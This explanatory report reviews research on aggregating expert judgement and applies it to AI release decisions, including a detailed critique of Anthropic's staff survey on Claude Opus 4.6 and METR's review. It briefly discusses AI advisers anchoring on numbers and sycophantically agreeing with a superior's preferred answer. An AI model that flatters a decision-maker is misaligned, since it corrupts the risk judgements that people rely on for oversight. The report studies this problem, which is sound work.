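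Earlier tests were less favourable to weighting. Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for weighting in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against weighting. If one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, they deserve equal weight after equal numbers of heads and tails, and their combined forecast is 50%. Setting aside one tail as the test leaves an extra head among the remaining tosses, so the expert who said 80% gets four times the weight of the other. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, which leaves 32% for the missing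 tail. Setting aside a head has the reverse effect, so the weights always favour the expert who gave the missing result a lower probability.

In 2015, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe raised the more basic objection that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replies that their evaluation did not use extensive public data on experts' performance. Cooke and colleagues later tested this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If differences between experts were only luck, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts therefore seem to be consistently better than others, although Cooke and colleagues think luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

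Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the large validation studies, so results from other teams deserve attention. Hanea and colleagues applied his weights to a group of forecasters in a tournament and found a small improvement over equal weights that was not statistically significant. However, they had chosen those forecasters for their good records, which left less room for weighting to improve the result.

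An AI company would also need to find suitable test questions. Cooke and colleagues suggest looking for measurements that somebody has made but not published. For example, reviewers could predict how earlier systems scored on internal tests they have never seen.

### Comparing the protocols with ordinary meetings

Graefe and Armstrong randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, which answered ten factual questions with percentages. Eleven groups held ordinary meetings, and the other 33 were split equally among three other methods. One of these was a prediction market, in which members traded contracts and the final price served as the group's answer.

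| Method | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Nominal group technique | 5.92 |
| Delphi | 5.62 |

The overall differences were not statistically significant. Delphi beat ordinary meetings on two questions and tied on eight. It was also the only method significantly more accurate than averaging the private estimates members had made beforehand. Groups like these would therefore have got most of the benefit from that average alone.

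There was little for the structured methods to correct in this experiment, because the students had no boss in the room and each knew little that the others didn't. Each question also contained an anchor, such as the share of Americans over 65 in 1900 for a question about the share in 2000, and everyone saw it whichever method they used. Ordinary meetings would probably have done worse in a group with a hierarchy.

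Older studies tend to favour structured methods, but not conclusively. In a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, Delphi did better than unstructured discussion in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Graefe and Armstrong excluded two of these studies because they didn't measure the accuracy of numerical estimates, which left three favouring Delphi and one favouring discussion. In a 1973 experiment, Gustafson and colleagues found the nominal group technique more accurate than both meetings and Delphi, but Fischer found no differences in 1981.

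People's feelings about a method are a poor guide to its accuracy. The students liked the nominal group technique best and rated ordinary meetings above Delphi on most points, but they had the most confidence in Delphi's answers and the least in those from ordinary meetings.

### Tests of IDEA

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and shark catches. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups. Fifty-eight people completed both rounds, and the answers to 13 of the 14 questions later became known.

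Averaging improved accuracy, as expected. After the second round, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. The pooled judgement of all 58 people was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine, which is consistent with correlated errors limiting the effective number of judges.

The second round brought a smaller improvement. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. But when a group's average best guess changed, it moved towards the truth only about 52% of the time. Some of the largest gains came from correcting mistakes, such as when one participant changed their answer to the starfish question from 60 to 0.6.

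Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, which is another reason to base any extra weight given to the head's judgement on her record.

Hanea and colleagues report similar results from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 people used IDEA to forecast world events, such as whether Turkey would release a particular prisoner by a certain date. Together they covered 155 questions, though nobody answered more than 96. Most of those who changed their forecasts after discussion moved towards the right answer. Neither this study nor the one on the reef included a control group that answered twice without seeing anyone else's estimates, so some of the improvement may come from thinking again.

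### Estimating the risks of AI

A test can show that an AI model can solve a hacking exercise, but not how much more damage criminals would do with the model's help. Several recent projects have used structured elicitation to estimate that additional damage.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts looked at the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve in Cybench, a set of security exercises. They then used the IDEA protocol to estimate the probability that a criminal group with access to the model would succeed in developing and deploying malware. The researchers repeated this with harder tasks so that they could draw a curve relating test results to risk.

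Even when experts answer privately, each can anchor on her own previous estimate, so going from easy tasks to hard ones may introduce an order effect. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* warns of a similar problem in medical trials, where experts are likely to base their estimate for one treatment on their estimate for another. Giving half the experts the tasks in reverse order would show how much the order affects their estimates.

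*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked nine experts to estimate many parts of an attack over two rounds. One model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies had ten risk factors, each at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. The IDEA guide recommends no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, and tired experts may well rely more on their previous answers.

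*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the same experts for every part of a model, because estimating one part helps them estimate the others. But one person's misconception can then affect all of that person's estimates. If a model multiplies ten factors and an expert overestimates each by 20%, her final figure will be about six times too high. With different experts for different factors, some of the errors would probably cancel.

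The same paper also runs a simulated Delphi in which AI models play the experts, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) aims to evaluate such panels rigorously. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found simulated experts appealing because human experts are scarce and expensive, and few know both AI and the relevant kind of harm. They also took encouragement from studies in which AI estimates correlated highly with those of human experts or with known answers. They recommended putting the simulated experts through a structured process such as Delphi, as one would with people.

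A high correlation with human experts doesn't guarantee that an AI panel's ratings are accurate, because the panel could rank the risks just as people do and still rate every one too high. *Scalable Delphi* cites a 2024 study by Mueller and colleagues that found roughly this pattern. In that study, AI ratings of future scenarios correlated moderately with human ratings but were biased upward. If an AI panel does reproduce the human experts' views, including their mistakes, adding it to the human panel provides little new information.

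Separate runs of a model can answer without seeing each other's estimates, and they have no superior to defer to. But they share the same training, which affects their answers more than the different professions they are assigned. Kohli's nine different models were equivalent to only about two independent judges, and nine personas from one model would probably be equivalent to fewer. Cooke's test questions offer a way to compare the two kinds of panel, if the answers became known only after the model's training ended.

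## What discussion adds once independent judgements are on record

A group that has collected private estimates could average them and stop there. In Delphi and IDEA, people also see each other's answers and then answer again. Two well-known experiments gave conflicting results on whether this second round makes the group's answer better.

### Seeing other people's estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, split into groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, five times each. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's estimates on two others, and nothing on the remaining two. They earned money only for being close to the truth, so they gained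 nothing just by agreeing with each other.

When students saw other people's estimates, the spread narrowed sharply, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so anyone looking for it in the middle would have been wrong more often. The students also grew more confident than those who had answered alone. These effects appeared even though the students had no leader, did not talk to each other and were under no pressure to conform.

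Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, reached a more favourable conclusion with 1,360 people recruited online. Participants estimated things like the number of sweets in a jar. Those in networks of 40 then saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to, and revised their own twice. In decentralised networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in centralised networks a randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else.

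| Network | Change in error of the mean | Change in error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | −10% | −12% |
| Centralised, central person's estimate pulled towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
| Centralised, central person's estimate pulled away from the truth | +19% | +32% |

Across all the questions, centralised networks showed no reliable improvement. Decentralised networks improved because people with accurate first estimates tended to change them less, so the average moved towards their estimates. Control groups, whose members answered three times alone, showed no significant change in the mean or median.

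Becker and colleagues argue that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a gain of this size. That is plausible, but a group also can't count on a 10% improvement. When Becker later ran an experiment with financial forecasts, individuals became more accurate but the group averages barely changed. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed data on 2,885 people and found that the effect of the network's structure depends on how the first estimates are distributed.

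### Whose accuracy counts

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. For any set of estimates,

Average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the estimates

In the Zurich study, the variance fell and the group's error stayed about the same, so individual error had to fall. Simon Farrell reanalysed the data and pointed out this improvement. Rauhut (2011) accepted it in *Reply to Farrell* but argued that asking many people instead of one had become less valuable.

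The two measures can move far in opposite directions. Suppose five reviewers predict what percentage of attacks will get past a system's filter in a test, and the result is 20%. The head of the group says 5%, and each of the others then moves their estimate halfway towards 5%.

| | First estimates | After hearing the head |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates (%) | 5, 15, 20, 25, 45 | 5, 10, 12.5, 15, 25 |
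| Average (%) | 22 | 13.5 |
| Squared error of the average | 4 | 42 |
| Variance | 176 | 44 |
| Average squared error of individuals | 180 | 86 |

Listening to the head halved the error in the last row but made the error in the third row ten times larger. The individual gain came entirely from the reviewer who began at 45%, since two of the others got worse and two ended up as far from the truth as before.

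Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, give a formula for how far a group's average will move:

Shift in the average = s × c × r

s is the standard deviation of the first estimates. A member's influence is the weight of her first estimate in the revised average, c is the standard deviation of influence divided by its mean, and r is the correlation between influence and first estimate. In the example, the head has an influence of 0.6 and everyone else 0.1, so c = 1 and r = −0.64. The average shifts by 13.3 × 1 × (−0.64) = −8.5 points. If everyone had equal influence, c would be 0 and the average would stay at 22% however much people converged.

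Pilgrim and Becker also reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers, including the Zurich data and those of Becker and colleagues. Estimates became more alike in 90% of the trials. People who changed their estimates usually improved, and in decentralised groups and open discussions this was true even when the group's average got worse. In centralised groups whose average got worse, people who changed their estimates improved no more often than chance. Even the most accurate quarter of participants were more likely to improve than to get worse, although the measure of expertise was rough.

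Discussion is probably worthwhile if the reviewers will then make separate decisions, such as how to test their own systems. A release decision uses one answer from the whole group, and the average of the first estimates is hard to improve on when reviewers have only numbers to exchange.

The type of average matters too. A few enormous guesses raised the arithmetic mean of the Zurich students' first guesses about the 198 murders to 838. The geometric mean, calculated from the average of their logarithms, was 174. Across all the questions, the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than individuals' first estimates only 21.3% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the average on a logarithmic scale. A company that compares first and revised answers should choose its average beforehand, or it may credit discussion with fixing a problem that a different average would have avoided.

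### When no member has enough facts

The participants in these experiments exchanged numbers, but members of a review group also know different facts. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, studied what is now called a hidden profile, in which the group as a whole has the facts that identify the best option, but each member's own facts point to a worse one. This is the strongest objection to relying on separate verdicts, because the group would get the wrong answer even if it collected them perfectly.

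Suppose three reviewers, Kim, Leo and Mia, must decide whether a system is safe to release. At first they think it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each fact below either doubles or halves the odds that it is safe.

| Fact | Who knows it | Points to |
|---|---|---|
| The system passed the standard tests | All three | Safe |
| The previous version caused no incidents | All three | Safe |
| A contractor got round the filter | Kim | Unsafe |
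| The monitoring software misses some languages | Leo | Unsafe |
| Withdrawing the system would take two days | Mia | Unsafe |

Three reviewers all know the same two reassuring facts, and each knows a different worrying one. Each reviewer's odds are therefore 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1, so all three vote that the system is safe and their average estimate is 67%. With all five facts, the odds are 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 to 2, and the system is only 33% likely to be safe. Someone who saw the three estimates could work this out only by knowing which facts the reviewers shared. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a courtroom example with the same structure, in which three people would each convict a suspect whom their combined evidence clears.

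Discussion often fails to bring out facts that only one reviewer knows. If each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows, a fact known to all three comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), while a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. If three worrying facts are each known to a different reviewer, all three come up in fewer than 3% of meetings (0.3³). Facts that everyone knows are also repeated more often, according to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*.

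Groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time when Stasser and Titus gave every member all the information, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. Lu and colleagues later combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Larger groups talked for longer but spent a greater share of the discussion on what everybody already knew.

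Groups make worse decisions when members start by announcing their preferences. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, gave some participants invented information about what their colleagues preferred. These participants solved hidden profiles less often than people who heard nothing about preferences, because they paid less attention to the facts that came afterwards. The British Psychological Society's website reports that real groups were also much less successful when they began by sharing their preferences. Opening a meeting by asking everyone for a verdict can therefore harm the decision even if nobody is senior or afraid to disagree.

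### Recording facts before verdicts

One reply to this objection is that people should write down their facts and reasons first. In the example, somebody merges the three lists into one, so Kim, Leo and Mia all read five facts instead of three, and nobody has to find the right moment to bring up the contractor. The reply also fits *Process gains in group decision making* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011), which found that the main fault in groups' discussions was pooling too little information, rather than a bias towards shared information.

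The list solves only part of the problem, because a reviewer may leave out a fact if she doesn't see why it matters. People also judge new facts in light of the opinion they already hold. Rothmund (2011) cites evidence that group members stick to poor first preferences even after a discussion has covered everything. By one estimate, this alone would make almost half of groups fail. Asking for an early verdict could make people more attached to it, though in the peer-review trial by Liu and colleagues, reviewers could revise a private score after clear new information.

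In the experiments on preferences, the harm came from learning what other people thought, which is no reason to avoid recording a verdict that nobody else can see. A facilitator could therefore collect facts and a private estimate from each member, circulate only the facts, ask for a second private estimate, and then reveal all the estimates for discussion. This would slightly change the order of IDEA, which reveals the estimates before the discussion. None of the experiments tested the whole sequence. However, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups brought out more information when members advocated for the options than when they talked freely, which suggests that a procedure can at least increase sharing.

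How much this matters depends on how often real decisions contain hidden profiles. Researchers build them deliberately, so the failure rate in the laboratory can't be assumed to hold in ordinary meetings. If the facts known to only one person usually support the same choice as the shared ones, separate votes will mostly be right. A company can't know in advance whether they do, and asking for a list of facts takes little effort.

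### What grant panels gain from meeting

Funding agencies have long asked reviewers to score research proposals alone and then discuss them as a panel. A proposal's true merit is hard to measure, but researchers can compare the scores that several panels give the same proposals. If discussion brings scores closer to a proposal's true merit, it should also bring the panels' scores closer to each other.

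Pier and colleagues found in 2017 that discussion increased agreement within panels but not between panels that had judged the same proposals. Much of the new agreement was therefore specific to each panel, which only a comparison between panels could show. A member who saw opinions converge could reasonably have thought that the meeting was working. Fogelholm and colleagues had reached a similar result with Finnish medical proposals in 2012, concluding that discussion did not make the final scores more reliable. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports that individual reviewers in that study agreed only weakly, with a reliability of about 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

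This may be partly because panels negotiate how to use the scale. Pier and colleagues recorded reviewers challenging each other's scoring, as in "your comments are meaner than your score", and scores changed when this happened. Such a challenge can correct a careless score. But if one panel decides to deduct one point for a minor flaw and another decides to deduct two, members of each panel will agree more closely while the two panels' scores still differ.

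Not every scheme has this problem. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that reviewers' independent assessments for a European Union programme agreed closely with each other and with the score after their consensus meeting. Where reviewers disagree more, choosing different reviewers may not help much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors they linked to disagreement had small effects.

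Grant reviewers mostly approve of discussion. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 671 people who had recently served on panels. About 88% called the discussions fair and balanced, and 71% thought they were very or extremely effective in influencing the outcome. Earlier studies it cites estimated that discussion moved only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

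The written comments were less favourable. One reviewer described opinionated members swaying quieter colleagues who had given better reasons, and another wrote that "the stronger reviewer will prevail". Several said that a good chair can prevent this, but nearly a third of respondents had not found their latest chair very effective. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists invited answered the survey, and those who commented on outcomes were more critical than the rest, so the comments can't show how often stronger reviewers dominate.

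They do describe a weakness in many panels. Typically only two or three members have read a proposal closely, yet everyone without a conflict of interest scores it. One respondent thought the others choose the assigned reviewer they like more and vote the same way. If so, an average of twenty scores would reflect only two or three judgements. The same could happen in a release meeting that includes people who have read only the summary.

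### Keeping the first and the revised answer

A review group should record each member's first estimate, the facts behind it, the revised estimate and the reason for any change, because either estimate can be the better one. If Leo moves from 67% to 33% after reading about the contractor and the two-day withdrawal, the decision-maker should use his revised estimate. If the five reviewers in the filter example move from an average of 22% to 13.5% and the only recorded reason is that the head said 5%, the first average deserves more trust.

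The first answers also show how much the members disagreed before they influenced each other. In the filter example, the estimates ran from 5% to 45% at first and from 5% to 25% afterwards.

A company can check whether its meetings help by comparing answers from before and after discussion over many questions with known outcomes. It should check the group's averages separately from the individuals' errors. People may also improve just by thinking again. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, individual error fell by 3% among those who revised alone and by 23% in the decentralised networks. A company could measure the improvement from rethinking alone by occasionally asking for a second estimate before any facts or opinions circulate.

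As with weights, the group should agree before the first round which answer it will use by default and what sort of reason would justify using the other.

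## How wording and follow-up questions steer staff surveys

A company can collect estimates privately and still push them all in one direction, because everyone reads the same question. The survey of 16 employees that Anthropic relied on in February 2026 shows how this can happen without a meeting or a first speaker.

Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If it could, company policy required Anthropic to explain the risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals and how the company had reduced them. Automated tests no longer settled the question, because the model passed most of them. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on the survey, according to the model's system card, the testing and safety document published with a release.

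The survey asked technical staff whether there was a greater than 50% chance that, within three months, better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. At first, 11 said this was unlikely, 3 said it was likely and 2 said the model could already do the job. Anthropic directly contacted the five who had not said it was unlikely, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

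### What the form told staff

METR reviewed Anthropic's argument and saw the list of survey questions. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is the fourth of Anthropic's AI safety levels), and its opening statement described it as a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4", so staff knew what depended on their answers. METR did not think it was inappropriate to tell them this, but found it plausible that the title and statement made them somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled out ASL-4.

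The most important question was in a table with a more leading label. According to the label, Anthropic wanted to understand which capabilities an entry-level researcher would have "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this might anchor staff towards understating what the model could do. The label contained no number, but it included the company's expectation and drew attention to the model's weaknesses. If selective recall causes some anchoring, wording like this should produce it. Neutral wording would cover the parts of the job the model could do as well as those it could not.

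The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was one in a thousand had to choose the same option. If all 16 respondents had believed the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. The number of people who put the chance below 50% is very little evidence that the risk was very low, which is what the company was trying to show.

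METR graded each problem as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant one created meaningful uncertainty about a claim but did not, in METR's view, affect that conclusion. These are its gradings of the problems with the survey:

| Problem | METR's grading |
|---|---|
| The lowest option covers everything below 50% | Significant |
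| Staff may judge AI's effect on their own work poorly | Significant |
| The title, opening statement and table label | Minor |
| Only 16 responses | Minor |
| Follow-up with the five whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| Reporting that "none" believed the threshold was met, though one person never said so directly | Significant, in the original review only |
| Leaving out that the survey asked about "modest" improvements | Minor, in the original review only |

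METR dropped the last two from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. It rated nothing as critical and agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it reached that view from other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

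METR doubted staff judgement because of its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity. It was especially sceptical that people could judge the limits of a model they had not used much. But the heaviest users might have work that is unusually easy to automate, so Anthropic had deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Respondents' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Earlier surveys, which focused on the heaviest users, had produced higher figures. The choice of respondents can therefore change the result, and METR recommended that Anthropic describe what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

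A larger sample would help with some of these problems. If 16 randomly chosen people all say no, as many as 17% of the staff could still hold the opposite view, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 160 people, that limit falls to about 2%. But a larger sample would not remove the bias from a leading label, which affects all 160 answers.

METR's criticisms of the wording are expert judgements. Nobody gave half the staff a neutrally worded version of the survey, so the size of the wording's effect is unknown.

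### Checking only the worrying answers

Anthropic had a good reason to contact the five, because several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their view that the model could replace a researcher. For example, some thought it was unlikely to handle week-long tasks even with human help, or said it had barely sped up their own work. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

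But nobody checked the other 11 in the same way. Suppose 4 of 16 staff truly believe that a model meets a threshold and 12 do not. If a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer, one believer says no and three non-believers say yes.

| | Believers counted | Non-believers counted | Total "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After checking only the "yes" answers | 3 | 0 | 3 |
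| After checking everyone | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Checking only one side produces a count of 3, which is closer to the true figure of 4 than the original 6. This is not a coincidence. If N people answer, T of them are believers and a share e of each camp misreports, then:

First count = T(1 − e) + (N − T)e

Count after checking only "yes" answers = T(1 − e)

The first count is wrong by (N − 2T)e and the second by −Te, so one-sided checking is more accurate whenever believers make up less than a third of the group. But one-sided checking can only remove "yes" answers, so its errors always make the model look less capable, and those are the errors a safety review should be most careful about.

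The same reasoning applies to the real survey. If Anthropic's explanation is right, 5 of the 16 respondents, or 31%, either misunderstood the question or changed their minds on reflection. If a believer had the same chance of choosing "unlikely" by mistake, the survey would have had about a 30% chance of missing one believer among the 16. The real chance may be lower, because imagining an easier threshold leads only to mistaken "yes" answers. But a believer who imagined a harder threshold would have chosen "unlikely" by mistake, and only a follow-up question to the other 11 could have revealed this.

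Several respondents thought the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level research and sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day with some human help. If any of them answered "unlikely", it might have been useful to ask them a follow-up question too. Only the five respondents who were asked one got a second chance to reflect.

A direct message may influence an answer as well as clarify it. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form, a milder version of the pressure that comes from rank, but it called this a minor issue. Anthropic's summaries of the conversations gave METR no reason to expect strong pressure, although METR did not see the conversations themselves.

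One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic's interpretation may be correct, but METR objected to counting the answer as a no. METR suggested reporting instead that one participant had not answered directly and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

Anthropic could have avoided most of these problems by sending all 16 people the same written clarification, letting them privately confirm or change their answers, and publishing both sets of answers. The system card's summary says that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job, but the original split of 11, 3 and 2 doesn't appear until a later section.

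Deciding in advance what result would count against the model would also have helped. Anthropic set no such limit, though it expected a model that had crossed the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses". Five out of sixteen may or may not be "many", and that is easier to judge fairly before knowing who the five are.

### Question order and answer scales

An earlier survey question can change the answer to a later one. In a 1948 American poll that Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley analysed, about 37% of people said the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send back the news as they saw it. Among people who had just answered a similar question about American reporters in Russia, the figure was 73%. Most people wanted Russia to let American reporters in, and after saying so, many felt they should apply the same rule at home.

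Staff may try to be consistent in the same way. A researcher who has just said that a model can't manage a week-long task will find it awkward to say that it could replace a colleague. If the question about replacement comes first, she may answer it without thinking about week-long tasks. That order could have produced the contradictory answers that led Anthropic to contact staff, though misreading the threshold could equally have produced them.

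As with the order of evidence, Anthropic could give half the respondents the questions in a different order. In a group of 16, this would balance the effect of order, but the group would be too small to measure it. Even if one of the eight people given one order said yes and four of the eight given the other did, the difference could easily be chance.

The range of answers a survey offers also affects what people report. In 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how much television they watched each day. Among those whose highest option was "more than 2½ hours", 16% chose it. Among those whose lowest option was "up to 2½ hours", about 38% chose a higher one. People seemed to assume that the middle of the scale described a typical person and placed themselves in relation to it.

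This makes the likely effect of Anthropic's answer options less obvious. The replies fell into three groups, "unlikely", "likely" and "already possible". If those were the only options, two of the three were affirmative, and staff may have assumed "likely" was the normal answer. The options would then have steered staff in the opposite direction from the label above them, which suggested that the capabilities were missing. The two effects need not cancel out, and the results don't show how large either was.

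To repair the form, METR suggested either adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people write any percentage. Adding the option would separate a 45% chance from a tiny one, but the television study implies that staff might also take it as a sign that tiny chances are normal to report. A blank space for a percentage avoids this and gives the company numbers it can average, so it is the better choice.

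### Later surveys at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of a similar survey about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 16 | 18 |
| Already a replacement | 2 | 1 |
| Replacement within three months | 3 ("likely") | 4 ("50% chance") |
| Follow-up | Five people contacted | None |
| Headline result | 0 of 16 | 1 of 18 already, 4 of 18 within three months |

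Staff's first answers were similar in the two surveys, at 5 of 16 (31%) and then 5 of 18 (28%). Comparing only the headlines would suggest a large shift in opinion, from nobody to more than a quarter of the group. The surveys may have differed in other ways, but most of the apparent change comes from the follow-up.

Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would have lowered the Mythos Preview numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6, but this time the company left the answers as they were, which made the record cleaner. Its prediction shows how a company can come to expect follow-up to move results in one direction, even though a conversation with the 13 other people could only have raised the numbers.

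The sample was only slightly larger, and the reported answers still centred on a 50% chance. METR had sent Anthropic its list of objections on 25 March but did not publish the review until May, so the survey may have come too early to reflect METR's advice. Anthropic reported the results briefly, without giving the wording of the questions or saying how it chose the 18 people.

The more important change was that the survey mattered less. Anthropic's policy now set a different threshold. A model would meet it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic said it based its view that Mythos Preview fell short mainly on experience using the model in daily work. The responsible officer judged this from conversations with employees and observations of their work. Staff opinion therefore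 still counted, but outsiders would find it harder to check than a survey. Anthropic also began tracking how quickly its models improved on a large set of tests.

By autumn, staff estimates and measurements were far apart. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls on the workplace chat service Slack, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This figure was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence.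 Employees had put little effort into their answers, and faster work by individuals does not necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The two figures don't necessarily conflict. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run and AI makes the other half go 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Employees may be right about their own productivity and still mislead anyone who uses their answers to estimate the company's pace.

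A question about the company's pace is also harder for staff to answer from experience, so reviewers need other evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

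## How an AI adviser's answer shifts with what it is shown first

A company that doubts its staff survey could put the same question to an AI adviser, which has no manager to please but can still be influenced by earlier text. A language model writes its answer a small piece at a time and calculates each piece from all the text in its context: its instructions, any attached documents, the conversation so far and the words it has already written. In the release meeting, that text included the head's 5% and the engineer's 8%, and the AI adviser answered 6%. A user's opinion, an earlier estimate in a document and the model's own previous answer can all act as a first statement.

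Suppose the head types, "I think the risk is about 5%. Would you call it (a) acceptable or (b) too high?" The model might anchor on the 5%, as it might on any number. It might favour option (a) because it comes first, which is an order effect. Or it might agree because the head has shown which answer she wants, which is sycophancy. Deleting the number prevents the anchoring but leaves the other two problems, so measuring each effect separately helps.

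### Anchoring on numbers

A model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a researcher can measure how an anchor shifts the whole distribution instead of the single estimate a person gives. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) used this to repeat the wheel-of-fortune experiment on six small open models, the largest of which was Llama-2-7B. It used new questions, such as the percentage of UN members that are Asian countries, in case the models' training data described the original experiment. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 raised the models' average answer by a median of 7.17 percentage points. That is an anchoring index of 0.13, compared with 0.36 for people in 1974, though the figure for people comes from only one question.

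Those models are very old, and later work suggests that the index depends heavily on what a model knows. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On general-knowledge questions the median index was exactly 0. On questions about invented quantities it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. Telling the model it was in an anchoring experiment did not help.

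A release decision lies between these extremes, because the adviser has some relevant evidence but can't look up the answer. People anchor substantially when they have partial knowledge, and the study had not yet tested the model on such questions. A model that ignores anchors on trivia questions could therefore still follow the head's 5%.

The same caution applies to newer models, because some of the progress since 2025 may come from better knowledge of facts and not better resistance to anchors. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) asked models 50 factual questions after showing them a number 1.5 times too high or too low, which supposedly came from a random-number generator. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95. But GPT-6.1 Sol already knew so many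 of the answers that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for it.

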